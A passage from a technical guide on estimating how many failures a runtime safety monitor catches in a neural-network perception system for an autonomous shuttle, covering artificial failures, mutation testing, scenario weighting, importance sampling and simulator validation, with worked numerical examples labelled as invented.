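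The coverage estimate also depends on how the corruptions are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as an average over corruptions weighted by how often they occur, but their benchmark score weights all 15 corruption types equally. A developer who copies that scoring assumes that frosted glass is as common as fog.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for people to notice, calculated to make a particular network fail. One standard technique makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, depending on which would increase the network's error. Others repeat smaller steps while keeping the total change within a limit. The coverage figure is the share of successful attacks that the monitor detects.

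That figure should stay separate from the rest. The frequency of attacks depends on the attackers, and an attacker who knows about the monitor can look for a change that fools both the monitor and the network. Ferreira and colleagues expect such inputs to fool generic monitors and recommend using specific monitors against them.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many papers on monitors report how well a monitor separates a network's ordinary test images from out-of-distribution images. The out-of-distribution images may come from another dataset with no classes in common, or from classes that the researchers removed before training. This test is convenient because an image's source determines whether it counts as familiar or unfamiliar, so nobody has to check the monitored model's answers. The result is therefore the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor detects, not the share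 of the model's failures.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how many of a network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject. They used 27 out-of-distribution sets made from novel objects, altered images and adversarial attacks, with two networks for each. The simulated detector rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, so it missed every error the network made on a familiar image. The median share of errors it rejected was below 93% for novel objects and lower still for altered images and attacks.

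Even those results depend on how many unfamiliar images the researchers put in:

coverage of a perfect detector = *n* × *a* ÷ (*n* × *a* + *m* × *e*)

Here *n* is the number of unfamiliar images and *a* the network's error rate on them, while *m* and *e* are the same quantities for familiar images. One network in the paper labels 93.7% of familiar images correctly, so it makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them. With 10,000 images of novel objects, all of which the network must mislabel, the perfect detector's coverage is 10,000/10,630, or 94%. With 100 such images, it is 100/730, or 14%. A shuttle on a fixed route probably meets far more familiar scenes than novel ones, as in the second case.

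It is also unclear which inputs count as out-of-distribution. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the images' brightness, the same network still labelled 80.4% of them correctly. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one if the testers classed these images as out-of-distribution, and would accept every error on them if the testers classed them as in-distribution.

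Scoring monitors on unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong outputs can also distort comparisons between them. Guérin and colleagues tested six real monitors on the same images, scoring them once on how well they detected unfamiliar inputs and once on how well they detected wrong outputs. One monitor, which rejects internal values outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of wrong outputs but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For the five monitors that need a threshold, the team used the setting that best balanced detections and false alarms, and left open how a developer should choose one in practice.

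Testers can fix this with little extra work by keeping the unfamiliar images, checking the network's outputs against the correct answers, and scoring the monitor on the wrong outputs. Ferreira and colleagues recommend this, and add that the test should include every threat identified in the safety analysis, since detection may vary between threats. A detector of unfamiliar inputs can still be useful alongside other checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats it as one part of monitoring, together with checks on sensor data, context, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs.

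### Mutated weights, training data and training code

Mutation testing comes from conventional software engineering. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with a small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A good set of tests should expose every altered copy, or mutant. With a neural network, the tool can alter either the trained model or what goes into its training.

Altering the finished model is quick. DeepMutation++ can add noise to weights, shuffle them, silence neurons, or remove a layer. These changes are meant to imitate development errors, while bit-flip injection, which looks similar, imitates hardware faults.

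Altering the training data or training code takes longer because every mutant needs training from scratch. Humbatova and colleagues built DeepCrime to make such changes. According to *DeepMetis* (2021), they proposed 35 kinds of change, known as mutation operators, and implemented 24. Most came from an existing taxonomy of real faults in deep-learning systems. The operators include mislabelling or deleting some of the training data, lowering the learning rate and replacing the loss function. DeepCrime searches for settings at which the damage is detectable but not obvious.

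To estimate coverage from mutants, the developers run each mutant and the original network on the same images, keep the images that only the mutant gets wrong, and count how many of those trigger the monitor's alarm. The result is harder to interpret if the monitor uses internal activations. If the developers fitted the monitor to the original network, a retrained mutant may look abnormal on every image, including those it gets right, and measured coverage will then be close to 100% even if the monitor can't detect errors. If they refit the monitor to each mutant, they test the monitor's design rather than the copy that will run on the shuttle.

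Mutation is most useful to them when they suspect a particular gap in the training data. They could remove every seated person from the training images, retrain the network, refit the monitor as usual, and measure how often the monitor detects the resulting failures to recognise wheelchair users. This is a targeted version of DeepCrime's operator that deletes training data. The test would show whether a monitor of this design could have compensated for the labelling mistake described earlier.

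### Rendered scenes

A renderer can create scenes that would be dangerous or impractical to stage, and it can provide the position of every object in them. Dario and colleagues' runway images came from Google Earth Studio, with the aircraft's position and attitude recorded for each one, so they could check whether each image fell within the approach they had designed the network for. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images did, and they discarded the rest.

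The generator could not supply information on weather or lighting, so the operating-conditions monitor could not check either, and the team added fog and noise to the images afterwards. The dataset also contains real landing footage, but the team left it out because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. Their 20% coverage for the image monitor therefore applies to rendered runways and could be higher or lower on real footage, where both the network's mistakes and the image statistics may differ.

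### Kind, frequency and ease of detection

Whether artificial failures can replace real ones depends on their representativeness, or how closely they resemble real failures in kind, frequency and ease of detection. Some of these properties matter more for coverage than others.

Suppose 70% of the shuttle network's real hazardous misses happen in low light, and the monitor detects 80% of them. The other 30% are misses of wheelchair users in good light, and it detects 30% of those. Its real coverage is 65%. The developers test it only on photographs that they have darkened with a program, and it detects 90% of the resulting misses. The test has overestimated coverage by 25 points, and a formula can divide up the error:

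test coverage − real coverage = sum of (*g* − *f*) × *a* + sum of *f* × (*a* − *c*)

For each kind of failure, *f* is its share of the real failures, *g* its share of the artificial ones, *c* the detection rate on real failures and *a* the rate on artificial ones. The first sum is the error from testing the wrong mix:

(1 − 0.7) × 0.9 + (0 − 0.3) × 0.3 = 0.18

The second is the error from failures that are easier to detect than real ones of the same kind:

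0.7 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.07

The test includes no artificial misses of wheelchair users, so the calculation uses the real rate of 30% for both *a* and *c*.

For the figure to be unbiased, only the total has to be zero, which means the artificial failures must be as easy to detect, on average, as the real ones. A test set with the wrong kinds of failure in the wrong proportions would still give the right answer if the monitor happened to detect 65% of it. But developers cannot rely on that, and a set that suits one monitor by chance may not suit another. Matching the kinds and frequencies of real failures makes equal ease of detection more likely. If only the frequencies are wrong, developers can reweight the results, but reweighting cannot add a missing kind or correct a detection rate that is too high within a kind.

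How easily a monitor detects a failure depends on what it observes. To test the laser comparison, the developers could take recordings in which the network found everyone and delete one person's mark. No real failure happens this way, but the comparison receives the same information as in a real miss, a solid object with no mark. The resulting coverage would be too high only if the people the network really misses are also harder for the laser to register, as someone in a dark coat may be. The same deletion would be useless for testing a monitor that reads activations, because the activations would still be those of a successful detection.

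The Bureau of Indian Standards document supports this way of thinking in clause 11.5.2. It describes a fault model as a simplified abstraction of real effects, and observes that different chains of events often lead to similar errors. An artificial failure can therefore have the wrong cause and still be a fair test, provided that the resulting error looks the same to the monitor. For machine learning, the clause lists four aspects relevant to fault models:

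- the data sets used for training, validation and testing;
- the model itself;
- the learning process;
- the connection between the machine-learning life cycle and the safety life cycle.

Mutation tools address most of this list, but the completeness promised in the clause applies only at the chosen level of abstraction. A team can apply all 24 DeepCrime operators without testing every way its network can miss a person.

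### How closely mutants resemble real faults

*DeepMutation* (2018), which introduced several of these techniques, left the comparison between mutants and human mistakes to future work. Researchers have nonetheless used mutants as substitutes for real faults since then. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025), for example, draws on DeepCrime's collection of 850 mutants rather than on alterations to finished models, because such alterations do not derive from real faults and are less sensitive to the quality of the test data.

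Mutation testing of conventional software assumes that programmers write nearly correct code and that tests that expose simple errors also expose complicated ones. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites Panichella and Liem's 2021 criticism that these assumptions do not carry over directly to deep learning. Training is partly random, so the same change may cause an error in one run and not in the next. Real faults also often combine several mistakes, whereas each DeepCrime mutant contains one.

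Ahmed and colleagues then made what they describe as the first comparison of both kinds of mutant with real faults. From 221 published faults they kept 86 that they could reproduce and that changed the model's behaviour without crashing it. They trained each faulty version, its corrected version and each mutant five times. For every test image they calculated the share of runs in which the corrected version was right and the altered one wrong. Their measure of similarity compares these shares across all the test images:

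similarity = sum of the smaller share for each image ÷ sum of the larger share for each image

On four images, a real fault might cause errors in 100%, 60%, 0% and 20% of runs, and a mutant in 80%, 0%, 60% and 20%. The smaller share for each image adds up to 1.0 and the larger to 2.4, so the similarity is 1.0/2.4, or about 0.42. The score ranges from 0 for patterns with no overlap to 1 for identical patterns.

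Mutants made by altering training were significantly more similar to the real faults than mutants made by altering finished models, but they take much longer to produce. Ahmed and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, in which altering finished models was about 61 times and about 150 times as fast.

The better kind of mutant is still not very realistic. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, applied the same measure to DeepCrime's operators and found median similarities of about 0.15 to 0.30. Some mutants scored above 0.6 and a few came close to 1, but no operator produced realistic mutants at every setting. The researchers also measured how hard each mutant was to expose. About 19% to 25% of mutants were above the median on both difficulty and realism, compared with the 25% expected if the two were unrelated. A developer therefore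 cannot assume that a mutant that is hard to expose is realistic.

They used these scores to discard settings that rarely produced good mutants, then checked the selection on faults they had not used to make it. The number of mutants fell from 4,939 to 2,194, and the share above both medians rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. Typical realism barely changed, so the method mainly saves computing time.

These measurements are only indirect evidence about coverage. They compare which images expose a fault when the correct labels are known, but a monitor does not have those labels. A mutant and a real faulty model could fail on the same images while producing quite different activations. The real faults are also mostly development mistakes, such as an unsuitable activation function or learning rate, which a competent team would normally correct before release. The shuttle's remaining failures are those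 of the finished network, and this method, like the hardware campaigns, excludes every image that the unaltered network gets wrong.

### From synthetic to natural conditions

Researchers have studied corrupted images more thoroughly, but mostly by measuring the monitored model's accuracy rather than a monitor's coverage. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as corruptions and adversarial attacks, and others used unmodified photographs collected differently from the original test set.

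Better classifiers tend to do better on everything, so the team removed that effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected of a standard model that is equally good on ordinary images

If standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary images usually reach 70% on altered ones, a model that reaches 75% has an effective robustness of five points. Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on synthetically altered images with their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected replica of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. One exception was that models trained to resist attacks were also more robust than expected to small changes between neighbouring video frames, though they were usually less accurate overall.

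Weather is closer to the shuttle's problem. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial and real bad conditions for models that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. It tested the same models on photographs from the Cityscapes collection, artificially corrupted at medium strength, and on real photographs of similar streets in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

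| Real condition | Artificial corruption | Correlation of model performance |
|---|---|---|
| All adverse conditions | Average of 15 corruptions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Fog | Frost | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Night | Brightness | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a developer should not assume that a corruption is the best predictor for the condition it is named after. Artificial snow predicted performance well, even though it does not look much like real snow to a person.

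Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and even that researchers need not photograph such conditions. This goes too far for a safety case. Unlike Taori and colleagues, they did not remove the effect of general model quality before correlating performance, so part of the 0.76 correlation may arise only because good models do well on both synthetic and real corruptions. A high correlation also doesn't mean that coverage is similar on artificial and real failures. If three monitors covered 90%, 80% and 70% of artificial failures and 45%, 40% and 35% of real ones, the correlation would be perfect, but every artificial figure would be twice the real one.

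The few results on monitors themselves are less encouraging. Dario and colleagues' image and model monitors both had 20% coverage on uncorrupted images, but on corrupted copies the image monitor had 82% and the model monitor 19%. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their failure predictor with three methods that detect unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary photographs, the person detector found about 65% of the people in images those three methods accepted, hardly more than with no monitor, and 84.5% in images the predictor accepted. On sketches, two of the three methods did better than the predictor, the best by 34.1% to 29.5%. The comparison is not clean because false alarm rates may have differed between the image sets, but a team that had tested only on sketches could have rejected the monitor that works best on photographs.

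### What artificial failures are good for

Artificial failures are useful even where they cannot supply a coverage figure, in part because they are repeatable. Developers can test two monitors on exactly the same fogged images, and test a third on them a year later. Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed their set of corruptions partly to stop researchers from choosing favourable tests or changing the benchmark.

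Artificial failures can also expose a monitor's blind spots, even if they aren't representative. Medium frosted blur raised the runway network's failure rate from 20% of images to 39%, but the image monitor detected only 16% of those failures. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught more. This result alone shows that the monitor cannot be relied on when the lens mists over, however rarely that happens. Developers can conclude much less from good results on artificial failures, because those failures may have been easy to detect.

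Artificial failures are less useful for ranking monitors than proponents suggest, because the ranking can change with the test set. Ranking is reasonable when the monitors face the same kind of failure, have the same false alarm rate, and are scored on detecting wrong outputs. Under those conditions, a thousand artificial failures can distinguish two designs that a few dozen real ones could not.

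### Checking the figure against real failures

The way to find out whether artificial failures are as easy to detect as real ones is to compare the two directly. The shuttle's developers could proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on labelled recordings and collect its real misses. There will be few hazardous ones, so include harmless misses too, but mark them, because a monitor may do worse on people in the shuttle's path.
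2. Set aside a share of these misses before designing the monitor. Divide the recordings by place and day, not by image. Dario and colleagues divided theirs by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked training data into the validation set.
3. Make artificial failures of the same kinds, and keep only the cases in which the network actually fails.
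4. Train the monitor, choose its threshold and select among designs using other data only.
5. Run the finished monitor once on both sets, and report the detection rate for each kind of failure together with the false alarm rate.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, and supply an extra corruption in each of their four groups for other experiments. They cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for others, so a monitor tuned on the test corruptions may detect few others. The images used to set the threshold should also be new to the monitored model. Zimmermann and colleagues set their threshold on images that were not used to train the monitor, but these came from the collection used to train the person detector. The detector probably makes fewer mistakes on these images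 than on new ones, so the threshold may be less suitable for new images.

Suppose the shuttle's developers set aside 200 real misses and make 2,000 artificial ones, with these invented results:

| Kind of miss | Real misses detected | Artificial misses detected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 63 of 90 (70%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 12 points |
| Fog | 24 of 30 (80%) | 920 of 1,000 (92%) | 12 points |
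| Wheelchair users | 12 of 40 (30%) | None made | Unknown |
| No obvious cause | 21 of 40 (53%) | None made | Unknown |
| All | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1,740 of 2,000 (87%) | 27 points |

The monitor detected 87 (73%) of the 120 real misses of kinds that had been imitated, so the 80 misses of other kinds account for a little under half of the 27-point gap. Most of the rest arises because misses in artificial darkness and fog were easier to detect than those in the real conditions. The small numbers of real misses limit what the developers can conclude about each kind. Only 30 were in fog, so the gap between artificial and real fog has a margin of error of about 14 points and could be due to chance. The margin for low light is about 10 points, and that gap is probably real.

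The safety file should state the 60%, with the 87% beside it as a result on artificial failures. Subtracting the 27-point gap from the 87% would only give the 60% again, with the same uncertainty, so the 2,000 artificial misses do not make up for having only 200 real ones. If the developers study the undetected wheelchair users and improve the monitor, they will need new real misses to rate the improved version, because the original 200 will have become design data.

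## Weighting coverage over operating scenarios

The 60% that the developers measured on 200 real misses depends on where and when they made the recordings. If they drove mostly on foggy mornings because fog worried them, the figure reflects foggier conditions than the shuttle meets in service. Scenario-based estimation deals with this by measuring coverage separately in each kind of situation and weighting each result by how often that situation occurs in service.

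*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, which a system poses in a single scene or scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average over all its operation. A test of one scenario measures microscopic risk, but a safety file needs macroscopic risk. Measuring that average purely by driving would take an infeasible distance at the higher levels of automation.

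### From scenario classes to one figure

A scenario class is a group of situations that the developers treat as alike, such as driving into low sun. The classes must not overlap, and together they must fill the operating domain, meaning the conditions for which the developers designed the shuttle. The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Divide the operating domain into classes.
2. Measure each class's exposure, the share of operating hours that the shuttle spends in it.
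3. Measure how many hazardous failures the network has per hour in each class.
4. Measure the monitor's coverage of those failures in each class.
5. Combine the results.

The third step requires the hours spent in each scenario as well as the number of failures. If the shuttle had ten failures in low sun and ten in clear weather, but spent 90 times as long in clear weather, its failure rate was 90 times as high in low sun. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about automated cars, whose crash and disengagement counts cannot be used to estimate risk without a defined exposure.

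The formula for the last step follows from counting failures. Over *H* operating hours, the shuttle spends *e* × *H* hours in a class with exposure *e*. If the network fails hazardously λ times per hour there, it produces *e* × λ × *H* failures, and a monitor with coverage *c* detects *e* × λ × *c* × *H* of them. Adding up the classes and dividing detected failures by all failures removes *H*:

coverage = sum of (*e* × λ × *c*) ÷ sum of (*e* × λ)

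Each class therefore counts by its exposure times its failure rate. With three invented classes for the shuttle:

| Class | Exposure | Hazardous failures per hour in the class | Coverage in the class | Failures per million operating hours | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 99% | 9 | 8.9 |
| Rain or darkness | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 90% | 9 | 8.1 |
| Low sun | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
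| All | 1.00 | | | 118 | 67 |

Coverage is 67/118, or 56.8%. An analyst who weighted the three coverages by exposure alone would get 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.50, or 97.7%. This averages the monitor's coverage over all the shuttle's operating hours, most of which have no failures. Low sun accounts for 85% of the hazardous failures but only 1% of the hours. The monitor misses 51 failures per million hours, while an assessor relying on the 97.7% figure would expect it to miss fewer than three.

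Exposure weighting will usually overestimate coverage. The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that repeated learning from common observations can make a model overlook rare but critical conditions. A monitor fitted to the same data probably has the same weakness, so it tends to miss a larger share of failures in the conditions where the network fails most often.

The weights also depend on the network as well as the route. Popov and Strigini point out that two main programs facing identical demands can give a checker different outputs to judge. A retrained network or a new route therefore needs new weights. If the shuttle met low sun a tenth as often and clear weather correspondingly more, coverage would rise from 57% to 79%.

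The method comes from earlier work on fault injection. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) recommended drawing both the injected faults and the system's activity at random from those expected in operation. It also noted that the relative rates of different fault classes could refine a coverage estimate. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) developed the statistics for dividing the faults and activity into parts and sampling each part separately.

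Some situations, such as a car cutting in, are too brief to measure in hours. For these, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, multiply encounters per hour by the chance of failure per encounter. For lasting situations, such as following a truck, they multiply the share of driving time by the failure rate. Both products are in failures per hour, so the shuttle's developers can include both kinds of situation in the same sum.

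### Where classes and frequencies come from

Recorded driving is the best source of exposures because it shows how often situations occur, but it may not show how the new system performs in them. Werling and colleagues use BMW's customer cars to measure how often a scenario occurs and which speeds and positions are typical. Those cars carry an earlier generation of sensors, so a smaller development fleet supplies data on the new ones, and drivers re-enact the rare scenarios on a test track.

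Experts can add situations that no recording contains. Werling and colleagues advise them to start with features that change the consequences of a failure and to add its causes, such as rain, later. This keeps the first list short enough to work through, though they know of no method that ensures the list is complete. Coverage estimates need the causes soon afterwards, because a class of situations is useful only if the network's failure rate and the monitor's detection rate are fairly steady within it.

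Choosing those causes by intuition is risky. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a team tests what affects the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped vehicle. The team changes four factors one at a time over 100 trials and finds that the stopped vehicle's sideways offset and the car's own speed matter. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values in 96 trials and finds that the stopped vehicle's angle matters too. The data came from a formula in which the angle has an effect only at high speed, and the one-at-a-time trials had varied the angle only at low speed. A team that defined its classes from those trials would have left the angle out.

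*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) derives the classes from the network instead of the environment. For a freight train's obstacle detector, it proposes calculating which groups of obstacle images the network treats as equivalent. Testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have covered every group. If many images fit no group, the developers retrain the network and start again. This procedure tests the list of classes for gaps, which is rarely possible with lists written by experts, but it can find a gap only if the database contains images that fall into it.

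The third source is automated search, in which an algorithm varies speeds, positions and weather in a simulator and steers towards conditions that make the system fail. This can find combinations that nobody would have thought of, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the volume of the space of possible scenarios that is dangerous, without using scenario frequencies. It argues that this gives roughly the same result as a probability calculation for comparing highly automated vehicles. A coverage figure, however, must be accurate in itself, not just rank two vehicles correctly. If the developers treated the shuttle's three classes as equally common, they would get 50% on every route, including the one where the true figure is 79%.

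### Why a search for failures biases the figure

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare scenario testing with the older practice of testing software for bugs. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A search may find many such faults and miss one that causes a failure every five years. It may also report the same weakness hundreds of times, because an algorithm that has found a failure tends to search nearby for more.

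For coverage, the bias can go either way. Suppose that 98% of the people the shuttle meets in low sun are on foot and 2% use wheelchairs. The developers simulate 2,000 encounters, half with each group, because they suspect that wheelchair users are the harder case:

| | On foot | In a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters | 98% | 2% |
| Simulated encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous failures | 20 | 400 |
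| Failures detected | 16 | 100 |
| Weight | 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 | 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 |

Pooling the failures gives a coverage of 116/420, or 28%. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each failure a weight, equal to the probability of its scenario in real use divided by its probability in the test:

coverage = sum of the weights of detected failures ÷ sum of the weights of all failures

The weighted coverage in this example is (16 × 1.96 + 100 × 0.04) ÷ (20 × 1.96 + 400 × 0.04), or 64%. If the monitor had been better at detecting the failures that the test overrepresented, the unweighted figure would have been too high.

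Importance sampling can also reduce the number of tests needed, if it is done well. *Thales* (2022), on hardware faults in neural-network chips, compares ways of choosing which faults to inject. In the object detector YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolutional layer was about 100 times as likely to be faulty as one in the twelfth, and uniform sampling converged poorly. Estimates converged faster the more closely the sampling followed each fault's contribution to the final result. Bires and colleagues apply the same principle to bit flips. By that standard, the shuttle's developers ran too many wheelchair encounters. The 20 failures with people on foot carry 71% of the total weight, so the 64% estimate depends largely on them, and the next simulations should add more failures of that kind.

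The correction works only if the developers know or can approximate the test probabilities, and if every scenario that can cause a failure on the road had some chance of selection. An adaptive search rarely meets these conditions, because each choice depends on earlier results, and an expert's list of difficult cases rarely meets them either. The developers can still use failures found in these ways to define a new class, then draw a fresh random sample from that class to measure its failure rate and coverage.

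A search also remains a good way to find faults to repair. In a simplified model of a single fault, Zhao and colleagues show that spreading tests equally over *n* classes leaves less risk than random driving if the class containing the fault makes up much less than 1/*n* of operation, and more risk if it makes up much more.

### Checking the simulator

The 2,000 encounters took place in a simulator, and the weights correct only for how often it presented each scenario. If a simulated low sun impairs the network less than a real one does, the weights do not correct for the difference.

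Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimate of the failure probability lies within a chosen tolerance of the estimate from the road, with a chosen confidence. In their illustration, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They set the tolerance at two percentage points and require 95% confidence, but the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence only to 91%, so the team improves the simulator. The new version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios and just passes.

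The team then runs 50,000 scenarios and obtains a near-miss probability between 2.7% and 3.0%. That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a probability from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the check allowed a gap of two percentage points between simulator and road. A team that keeps adjusting its simulator until it passes the check may also be fitting it to the same 17 near misses.

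The check is much weaker for hazardous failures. If one scenario in 100,000 ends in such a failure, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain none, and a simulator that never produces one will match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat a failed check as good evidence of a problem, but want a pass to be supported by evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development. They also note that a simulator can match the road's failure probability while producing quite different failures.

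Different failures matter even more for coverage, since they may be easier or harder for the monitor to detect. The shuttle's developers should therefore rebuild recorded misses in the simulator, class by class, and check whether the network misses the same people and the monitor raises the same alarms. Werling and colleagues do something similar for the whole car. They run large numbers of scenarios through a simple model of the system, then repeat a selection of them with the real vehicle.

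The level of simulation also limits which monitors can be tested. Werling and colleagues' more detailed simulation runs the actual driving software, but gives it the true positions of objects with added errors like those measured in trials. It can test a monitor that compares object positions, but not one that reads a network's activations, because no network processes an image.

### BMW's example of a partly blocked lane

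Werling and colleagues' framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They developed it partly because ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle's risk limit down to its components but is vague about how. Their worked example shows the whole calculation for one scenario class. They used somewhat unrealistic numbers to keep the example clear, so the result does not describe the real car.

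The example sets its risk budget from human drivers, who cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours in comparable traffic, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system's rate has to be lower. In the scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle stopped partly in the lane, which happens once in 50 hours according to fleet data.

Three channels, using radar, a camera and a laser scanner, together act as a monitor. Each checks the distance to the obstacle, and the car brakes hard if two of them request it. They intervene only when the ordinary driving software, which the paper calls the comfort channel, does not react enough.

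Direct trials would need about two million runs without a failure to show that the whole design met its provisional failure target. The example instead uses 1,000 runs on a test track, with speeds and positions drawn from a distribution that fits the fleet data. The three channels miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) ÷ (trials + 2), which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% and avoids concluding that the first channel never fails. If the channels fail independently, at least two fail together about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters.

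Besides missing the obstacle completely, a channel may detect it too late. The researchers therefore model each channel's detection distance, the braking and the severity of a collision, and simulate 100,000 encounters. The chance of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this gives 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than seven times the budget for all scenarios combined. In the simulation, speed is the main cause, so the designers limit how much faster the car may go than the traffic in the next lane.

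The result depends heavily on whether the channels are independent. Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners can both have trouble separating stationary objects from the background, so they measure each channel on stationary obstacles. They also model speed and position as shared influences on the channels. Any common cause outside the model would still affect the result. If one made two channels miss together in just one encounter in 10,000, joint misses would be about ten times as frequent, and there would be a 90% chance that 1,000 track runs would not reveal it.

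The example's injury estimates cannot be read directly as coverage. A preliminary estimate put the chance of a fatal injury at 10% if the car did not react at all. On these figures, the three channels prevent more than 99.9% of the harm, and the scenario still exceeds the budget. But the simulation samples encounters by how often they occur on the road, not by how often the comfort channel fails in them. In BMW's production system, that channel combines data from all the sensors, so it probably fails most in encounters that are hard for the sensors, where the three channels are weaker too. The 99.9% figure repeats the error of weighting by exposure, here within a single class. To estimate coverage, the developers would have to simulate the comfort channel as well and count only the encounters in which it fails.

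### What a class hides

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much an overall figure can conceal. They ran a YOLOv12 object detector on a large collection of driving images and counted how many of the people in them it found, by weather and time of day:

| Condition | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
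| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

These are the detector's misses, including harmless ones, so they help estimate the failure rates in the formula but not any monitor's coverage. Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 17 of the 8,549 misses. On a route where one person in ten appeared in such fog, it would account for about a fifth of the misses. Because Herd and colleagues weighted the conditions by their frequency in the images, their combined estimate was the same as the pooled one. Dividing data into classes corrects the estimate only when the weights come from real operation.

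Dividing made the uncertainty about 21 times as large, by their measure, as in the pooled estimate. The pooled figure looked precise because it didn't account for how little the team knew about rare conditions and how often each one occurs.

Failures and coverage can vary even within a narrow class. Herd and colleagues mention that failures may cluster among people wearing dark clothing at night, whom their classes do not distinguish. In the shuttle's low-sun class, a coverage of 50% could be an average of 80% for people on foot and 20% for wheelchair users. That average would fall if a new care home brought more wheelchair users to the route.

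Finer classes are the obvious remedy, but they soon leave too little data in each class. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 classes. Herd and colleagues' images contained one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. Their method, which amounts to the same formula as BMW's, puts the chance of detecting such a truck at one in three and marks the estimate as highly uncertain. With no such trucks in the data, it would give one in two, which is purely an assumption. Wrong labels distort the estimates most in these small classes. When the team deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog at dawn, the detector's apparent performance in fog improved noticeably.

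The developers can look for hidden variation within a class by splitting it on any recorded factor, such as clothing or the angle of the sun, and comparing the two groups. A split is worth keeping if the failure rate or coverage differs clearly between the groups and their proportions could change in service.

Splitting scenarios into more classes cannot account for situations that nobody has imagined. Herd and colleagues say that their overall figure leaves these out. Werling and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked hazardous scenarios, and rely on monitoring the cars in use, with the option of switching the system off on stretches of road where incidents cluster.

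The estimate should still include a row for unforeseen situations, even though there is no data for it. If such situations took up 0.1% of the shuttle's hours and caused 0.05 hazardous failures per hour in that time, they would add 50 failures per million hours to the 118. The shuttle's coverage would then be 40% if the monitor detected none of the added failures and 70% if it detected them all. Both the 0.1% and the 0.05 are guesses, so the safety file should present the 56.8% as coverage of the listed classes only, as with the circuit board's unlisted failure mode.

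## Re-estimating coverage when the monitored model changes

The 56.8% also holds for only one version of the shuttle's network. Developers retrain networks often, and each new version fails in different situations, so coverage can rise or fall even if the monitor stays the same. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour increasingly differs from what the developers tested.

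Coverage depends on the monitored network as well as the monitor, so measuring it once and applying it to every new network's failure rate is a shortcut that Terrosi and colleagues call illusory. In Popov and Strigini's model of a main program and its checker, one cannot define the checker's coverage without assuming a particular main program or a population of possible ones.

### Easy and hard failures

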